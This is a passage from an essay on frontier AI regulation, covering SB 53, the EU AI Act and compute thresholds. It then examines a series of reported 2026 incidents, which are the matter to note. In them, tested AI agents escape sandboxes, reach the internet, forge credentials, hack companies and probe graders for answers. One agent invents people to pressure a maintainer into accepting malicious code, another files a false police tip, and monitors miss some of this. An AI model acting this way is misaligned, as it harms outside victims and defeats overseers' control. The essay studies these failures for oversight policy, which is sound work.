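Lawmakers considering how to regulate frontier AI in 2023 had no data comparable to the crash reports and mileage that now exist for driverless cars. The harms that worried them most, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, had not happened, so they had no cases to count or remedies to compare.

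The first American rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025 nearly 100 experts from 30 countries published the International AI Safety Report, which described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in what models can do may leave society unprepared and perhaps unable to prevent the harm. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes this passage when it discusses the more speculative risks of frontier models.

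California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

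Others also wanted evidence first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects their arguments and then argues against them. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with computers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton considered estimates of catastrophic risk meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. A group of 17 researchers asked for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal".

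These are good arguments against a law like SB 1047. Officials who cannot estimate a risk also cannot tell whether an audit or a shutdown switch reduces it. Casper and colleagues partly concede this. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, mostly by requiring documentation. A government unsure whether a food ingredient is harmful may reasonably hold off banning it, but that uncertainty is a reason to require a label. Casper and colleagues list 15 process duties, from registering models to reporting incidents, that would produce useful information whichever risks proved important. In February 2025 the United States fully met one of the 15, by having a government AI institute.

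Casper and colleagues argue that without such duties, the available evidence is slanted. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because plaintiffs may later obtain the documents. Fear of lawsuits can therefore prevent evidence from being created. A clean safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

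They are less convincing when they call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. That is plausible for companies that already publish most of this material, but the FAA and the Department of Agriculture collected reports that hardly anyone analysed. An agency in that position may think it is monitoring a technology when it isn't.

The expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto reached similar conclusions in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, count simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside observed harm. They recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check those disclosures. They also want a system for reporting harmful events, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The two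 camps were closer than their slogans made them seem, since five of the 17 researchers who had asked for a high standard of evidence also worked on this report.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) would go beyond reporting. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, they want regulators to intervene early, on incomplete information, when a failure could spread from one system to others. The cost of a precaution grows steadily, they argue, while the damage from a spreading failure multiplies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs 10 a month and prevents a failure whose damage is 1 in the first month and doubles every month. Waiting six months would save 60 but allow damage of 63, while waiting a year would save 120 but allow damage of 4,095.

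This calculation depends on the doubling. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, other cars did not become more likely to do the same, so regulators had time to investigate. A flaw in one model that thousands of companies have built into their products might be more like the invented example. The calculation also assumes that the precaution works, which regulators with incomplete information don't know.

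### Lawsuits and private certification

Ordinary tort law, under which injured people can claim damages, already applies to AI developers in the United States. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that such liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because the threat of damages makes them use what they know. It works badly when a company could do more harm than it could pay for. Frontier AI arguably meets both conditions. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed addressing the second by letting courts award punitive damages for small accidents that show a developer had risked a much larger one.

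Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that judges dismiss or parties settle the vast majority of tort cases, so very few harms lead to findings of fact in court or to precedent. This limits what regulators can learn from litigation, as it did with the FTC's privacy settlements. Ball accepts that courts can adapt to harms as they appear, and thinks liability suits many uses of AI. He objects to holding developers liable for what their customers do, which he compares to suing a telephone company over a fraud committed by phone.

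Ball also distrusts a central regulator, which he expects to be short of money, slow to adopt new technology and exposed to lobbying from every profession that AI threatens. He would have the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over misuse by customers. The bodies would compete, so people could compare different safety standards in practice. The bodies could also pass safety information between rival companies that might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

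Regulators could learn a lot from competition among certifiers, provided that certifiers did not try to win developers' business by being lenient. Ball proposes safeguards against this. But the legal protection would keep some information from coming out. Section 230 ended lawsuits before plaintiffs could demand a website's internal records. Protecting developers from misuse claims would have much the same effect, unless certifiers collected and published the information that courts no longer could.

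### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. The AGORA database of AI laws includes the act's text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

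The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must each publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including which capabilities they would treat as potentially catastrophic, what they do when a model reaches those capabilities, how they use outside assessors and how they manage the dangers of models that only their own staff use. They must review the framework every year and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days.

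California requires a large developer to follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but sets no minimum for what the developer must promise in it. The disclosure duty therefore becomes a rule of conduct whose content the company chooses. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise little, but publication creates pressure to promise more, because critics and competitors can compare frameworks.

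When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. According to the committee's analysis, this is because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model goes on sale.

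"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

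The definition matters for reporting because two of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" depend on it. The other two require an injury. (A model's weights, in the first row, are the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone who copies them has the model.)

| Kind of incident | Must someone be hurt? | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, alters or copies out a model's weights without permission | Yes, death or bodily injury | None |
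| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm must result | The risk must meet the definition above |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury | None |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Amendments narrowed the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, which now cover only certain employees.

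A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to state the cause, the remedy or how often the failure has happened, though it can amend the report later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office is required to review only the developers' reports.

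Business groups complained that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days. They also warned that criminals or foreign governments could steal the summaries of internal risks. Anthropic supported the bill, partly because it made the leading developers' voluntary practices binding and so stopped competition from eroding them. The bill also required incident reports, which were not among those practices.

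Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the codified text on Counsel Stack. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. Because so few companies train models this large, the Office may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous, including technical details other developers would need to look for the same fault.

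### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Act applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. This deadline is shorter than California's, so regulators should get warnings sooner but with less information about the cause. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that the Act lacks California's protections for whistleblowers.

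The Illinois legislature sent its governor a third law, SB 315, on 26 June 2026. It closely mirrors the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference is that it requires outside audits from 2028, a kind of check California had dropped. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones.

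Researchers will find it harder to compare states' frontier AI laws than they did breach notification laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If they do, the Illinois audits will affect the same models used in every other state, and researchers will have no unaudited group for comparison.

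The state laws may also be short-lived. The federal government has opposed them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that a presidential order or a national framework could lead to challenges to the laws or override them.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrections to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

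In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that makes these duties more specific. Under the code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The code counts theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, whereas California requires an injury.

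Companies that sell high-risk systems will also have to keep detailed records and report serious incidents. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them.

| Duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| EU: general-purpose models, including incident reports | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| California: frameworks and incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
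| California: first public summary of incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| New York: frameworks and incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| EU: national sandboxes | 2 August 2027 |
| EU: high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Illinois: outside audits | 2028 |

### Sandboxes and useful uncertainty

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a product under an authority's supervision. The AI Act requires every member state to have one. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small company building software to assess job applicants. The Act requires the software to be robust, but European standards bodies have not finished the standards for testing robustness. The company proposes a test, the authority responds, and the company changes the test or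 the software until both accept the result. They then write an exit report on what they did.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that this process needs some legal uncertainty. If the EU had already fixed a test and a pass mark, the company would just try to pass, and nobody would find out whether the test suited recruitment software. When the requirement is open, companies, auditors and officials have to work out what it means for a real system, and the EU can later write the results into standards. They call their model of this cycle a "bathtub", after a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman. In the model, the law puts pressure on companies, companies learn by adapting, and regulators pass the resulting evidence up to the Commission.

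They do not want the uncertainty to last, and they warn against leaving laws vague on purpose. They cite surveys in which companies delay investment because they cannot tell what the Act requires. The uncertainty also lets large companies use their greater expertise to steer the interpretation towards tests that are easy to pass.

The theory resembles the case for "due care" standards in Kotowski and colleagues' model of bank regulation, where officials watch how firms respond before fixing a requirement. It has little practical evidence yet, because most sandboxes are new or have not opened. Entry is voluntary, so a company with worrying test results can stay away. Under the Act, an exit report can become public only if both the company and the authority agree. The FAA's drone waivers did little to guide later applicants when the agency did not explain its reasons, and unpublished exit reports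 would do little to guide other companies.

Kolt and colleagues also prefer open-ended standards to detailed rules, because nobody can anticipate every contingency. They note that the AI Act does not specify what information would lead the EU to add a use to its high-risk list, and they consider this flexibility an advantage on balance. Officials can respond to surprises, but they are not obliged to act on any particular finding.

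### How compute thresholds aged

Legislators used computing power to decide which models to cover because it had been a good guide to a model's ability. For several years developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this suited regulators because performance rose fairly predictably with computing power and data, and because only a few companies could afford the largest training runs, so officials knew whom to watch.

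Reasoning models weakened the connection between training compute and ability. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Developers make these models by taking a pretrained model and training it further, rewarding it for solving problems. The finished model works through many intermediate steps before answering, so some of its ability comes from computing done during use, which a training threshold does not count. Kolt and colleagues note that in late 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics on which earlier models had solved 2%. According to Ball, many thresholds would not have covered the new reasoning models, even though these models were plainly at the frontier.

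SB 53 partly addresses this problem by counting the later stages of training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. It still does not count computing during use, and it cannot adjust for better training methods. Ball estimates that efficiency improves by around 400% a year. If that means a fourfold gain, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train this year could be matched with 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the European threshold.

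A fixed threshold can also become too broad. If training runs keep growing, it will eventually cover ordinary models from small companies. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds by arguing that governments cannot yet evaluate models well enough to use anything better, and that a company covered by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork. This answers the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but it doesn't address dangerous models that fall below them.

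Ball favors regulating companies instead of models, which would also cover what they build for internal use. California's revenue test partly does this, but business groups objected that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that small developers could build highly capable models. The state's expert group had made the same point.

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and designate models that fall below it, and independent scientists can alert the Commission to models it has missed. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology is to recommend new definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

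## The AI incidents of 2026: who found each failure, and how

On 21 July 2026, when California's SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test. Over the next three months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute acknowledged similar incidents. Nobody reported any injuries. Several of the organisations published detailed timelines, which show how long their failures went unnoticed and whether the new reporting laws helped anyone find them.

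The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks on their own by running commands and using other software. Most were taking tests of their hacking ability. Developers run these tests with some safeguards switched off to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous.

### Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking problems, in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been working separately found ways to exchange messages and get online, then searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and downloaded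 four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this activity.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they had entered its main systems, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received a security alert about activity inside its network on 19 July, and its investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day.

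OpenAI could have discovered the problem much earlier. Its timeline dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May, and an internal team saw examples of both in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared software service. The people who led the security team's repair did not know what the internal team had seen. The repair happened to delete the agents' messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

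OpenAI explained the cause on 26 August, about six weeks after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. Its models had all failed to solve the same 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a problem seemed impossible. OpenAI also found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the test system, and that these attempts had become more common during that run. Many agents had obtained the right answer days earlier but kept going because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had got it.

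METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period included the break-in but not the warning signs in May or the alert on 19 July, so the reviewers could not easily judge why OpenAI had taken so long to notice.

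### Did SB 53 require a report?

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's text supports the state on three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because those three require an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing suggests that the hack caused either.

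The fourth kind, deceiving the developer to get around its controls, requires no injury, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show materially increased catastrophic risk. I think there is a reasonable argument that OpenAI's agents met these criteria. They forged credentials to get further into OpenAI's network during a test meant to measure whether they could solve hacking problems, not whether they would escape. OpenAI has called the episode a "warning shot" for the world.

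The state's reading is defensible, though the law's wording allowed other readings. Getting past a control does not necessarily involve deceiving its owner, and stealing test answers does not obviously make a billion-dollar disaster more likely. The law also covers only models above its computing threshold.

The lack of a reporting duty made very little difference in July, because OpenAI told the public about the incident on the 21st and would have had until early August to file a confidential report. It mattered more in the spring, because if the law had covered unauthorised internet access without an injury, a report on what the internal team saw in late May would have been due around mid-June, about four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Even then, somebody at OpenAI would have had to recognise that the observations were reportable, and the company's security leaders had not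 heard of them by July.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, considers SB 53, the narrower of the two, a mistake. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Lawyers could still have argued about whether the risk had increased.

The European code of practice fits the incident better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and the research model was never put on that market. The duties are more likely to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model that played a smaller part in the incident.

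### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three break-ins. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

In all three cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the code before the library's automatic defences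 removed it about an hour later. The third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. State breach notification laws would not have helped, since they generally rely on the company that held the data to discover the breach.

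In August, while collecting files for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had missed. They included a break-in from January by an early version of another model. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious.

That result is reassuring, but Claude may be an imperfect judge of Claude models' behavior. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the situation as a simulation. The company's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught it.

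Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that strong claim about the models' beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It has not found a single root cause in the models' training.

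The revision came almost seven weeks after Anthropic found the first three incidents. If SB 53 had applied and had required companies to report a cause within 15 days, California would probably have received the July explanation, not the revised one. The business groups' complaint about the deadline therefore had some merit, although companies can amend their reports.

Anthropic also compared its models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, against about 30% for two newer models. Most of the regulators in the earlier histories knew less than this about their remedies within two months. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any particular change, because the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways. Before doing harm, the newer models also said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

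### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. It had given the agents it was testing internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI published the report a week later.

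AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43, a figure that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. Mythos 5's rate was therefore 21%, whereas Anthropic's first search had found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

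These rates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. All of AISI's runs had an open connection, while Anthropic's total included any run in which Claude could have obtained one. AISI also counted milder actions, such as leaving public messages for other agents. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many of Anthropic's runs could actually reach the internet. AISI's 21% is also uncertain. Even if its 43 runs had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, and they were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left behind.

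AISI attributes the behaviour to several conditions. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete without going out of bounds. OpenAI had also found that its agents went furthest out of bounds on problems they could not solve. But AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

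Warnings can spread slowly even among experts. AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. But OpenAI's announcement was about agents escaping from a closed environment, and AISI had left its environment open on purpose. Anthropic's cases were closer to AISI's, but Anthropic did not publish them until 30 July.

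### Actions on ordinary websites

The later discoveries were less serious and harder to count. On 25 September OpenAI said that its agents had accessed public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and the Census Bureau. It had found no sign that they accessed accounts or changed the commission's data (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity and notifying organisations whose systems they might have affected.

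Outsiders were finding other cases at the same time. Transluce, a research lab, found traces of agents' requests in data from a Portuguese web archive and from urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses these traces to identify failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archives. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and suggests that agents may still have been active in September, two months after the Hugging Face announcement.

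Press reports of these findings led Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, to investigate. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that within days the firm had traced activity by OpenAI's agents between March and 20 September to 55 websites. Most of the data the agents collected was public. This kind of research is weak at attribution, and Transluce acknowledged it could not clearly link some of the activity to OpenAI.

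On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases of its own, some involving US government websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds, including bypassing a restriction to reach paid data, and describes their impact as minimal.

In the best-known incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. It was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder. The tip claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", though the site gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in anywhere or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

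The Philadelphia police system marked a fake murder tip from an Anthropic model as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the department later criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it. The police had the tip all along, but Anthropic's records were the obvious place to learn that a model had written it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

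### Counting the discoveries

The table gives the first person or organisation to notice each incident, even if they did not know that an AI model was responsible.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed | Did SB 53 require a report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 13 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | The victim | No, says the state; arguable |
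| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April | 24 July | The developer | No injury or comparable harm |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | The developer | No injury or comparable harm |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test | 25–28 July | By 28 July | A government tester; the maintainer also caught the code | No; AISI is not a developer |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About two months later | The developer | No |
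| OpenAI's agents probe websites | March–September | By September | The developer and outside researchers | No |

There are eight cases, counting the three break-ins separately and the website probing as one. Developers found five, a victim found one, and a government tester found another. OpenAI and outside researchers each found parts of the eighth. No compulsory report revealed any of them.

The Meta and Google incidents also count as found by developers if the companies discovered them themselves. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during testing. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) includes Google among the companies with incidents, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

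Developers found a large share of the failures, but that does not mean they were watching closely. Anthropic had the records of the January and April break-ins for months, and found three break-ins within a day once it had a reason to search. An earlier warning from one of its own published tests had not prompted a search. In that test, Anthropic told a Mythos model to try to escape from a closed environment. The model escaped, then posted details of the escape on public websites without being asked. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an email the model sent, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*.

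Anthropic's search, which found Claude's break-ins, followed from Hugging Face's detection of a separate attack. Hugging Face stopped the agents and announced the attack, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had taken part, and Anthropic then searched its files. Anthropic says it did so because of OpenAI's disclosure. The timing of Meta's and Google's admissions suggests that they may have reacted in the same way, but does not prove it. Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with a security team that used AI models to reconstruct the attack. If the agents had attacked only companies like the ones Claude broke into, OpenAI might not have had a public report to connect with its alert, and Anthropic might not have searched in July.

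### Did voluntary disclosure work?

People who prefer voluntary disclosure can point to its speed and detail. Nine days passed between OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's. Waymo's regulators took longer than that to open an investigation after a car passed a school bus, even though there was a video. The companies also published far more than SB 53 would have required. Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident for others to study, and gave METR access to employees and to files from outside the period of the incidents. California's first anonymised summary was still months away.

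Critics can reply that the public learned only what companies chose to look for and disclose. OpenAI's announcement was not entirely voluntary, because Hugging Face had already gone public and might well have traced the attack. OpenAI also chose the dates its outside reviewers examined. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and its first explanation was more favorable to its models than the later evidence justified. Transluce and Asymmetric Security found activity that OpenAI had not disclosed, using traces that happened to survive on the public web.

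Both accounts are right about part of the record. Voluntary disclosure was very good at explaining causes once a company had decided to investigate, and I doubt that a short compulsory form would have done as well. But it was much worse at prompting investigations in the first place. OpenAI had several chances between 12 May and 13 July to notice what its agents were doing, and Opus 4.6's break-in went undiscovered for about seven months.

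When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders also can't tell whether a developer that has reported no incidents searched thoroughly and found none, never searched, or found something and kept it quiet. Lowering SB 53's reporting threshold would not solve this, because the law's 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models for break-ins while training and testing them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

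## Investigations, lawsuits and new rule proposals since summer 2026

After the break-ins of July 2026, American officials pursued individual cases and new rules at the same time. California and the FTC used their legal powers to question the companies involved, while state and federal politicians drafted requirements for the whole industry. Separate lawsuits, some of which predate the break-ins, concern what chatbots have told vulnerable users.

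### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). State law lets the attorney general demand documents, written answers and testimony by subpoena, and ask a judge to enforce the demand if a company resists. Investigators can use confidential business information in court but generally cannot publish it, so the public tends to learn little until an investigation becomes a lawsuit.

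California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, just under four months after the company announced the incident. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. By comparison, the FTC filed its complaint against the hotel company Wyndham more than four years after hackers first entered Wyndham's network.

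The complaint's most important new fact is that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The public had therefore heard of at most about a third of them. The gene therapy researchers of the 1990s reported an even smaller share of serious events on time, less than 6%, but they had a clear duty to report and OpenAI mostly did not.

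The count of 80 incidents doesn't show how often OpenAI loses control of its agents, because nobody has published how many test runs it covers. Some of the incidents may also have been minor. The state would need a description of each one to sort them by cause or severity, but it says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

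OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He also said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. His complaint about fairness is reasonable, since Anthropic, Meta and Google had break-ins too. The focus on OpenAI also limits what regulators can learn from the case, because evidence from one company will not show whether its testing was unusually careless.

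The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could reach a far larger total by counting violations another way, such as by the number of customers the company misled. The wording of any order would matter more for safety than the size of the penalty. A court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it did not specify what the company had to do, and an order to use "adequate" safeguards would have the same weakness.

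Bonta could bring the case without a law about AI by using California's general ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Much of the complaint compares OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments with what happened, as the FTC had done with GeoCities' privacy promises. This approach lets a state act on a harm that legislators did not foresee, but it also gives every other developer a reason to promise less in public.

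### The FTC's inquiry

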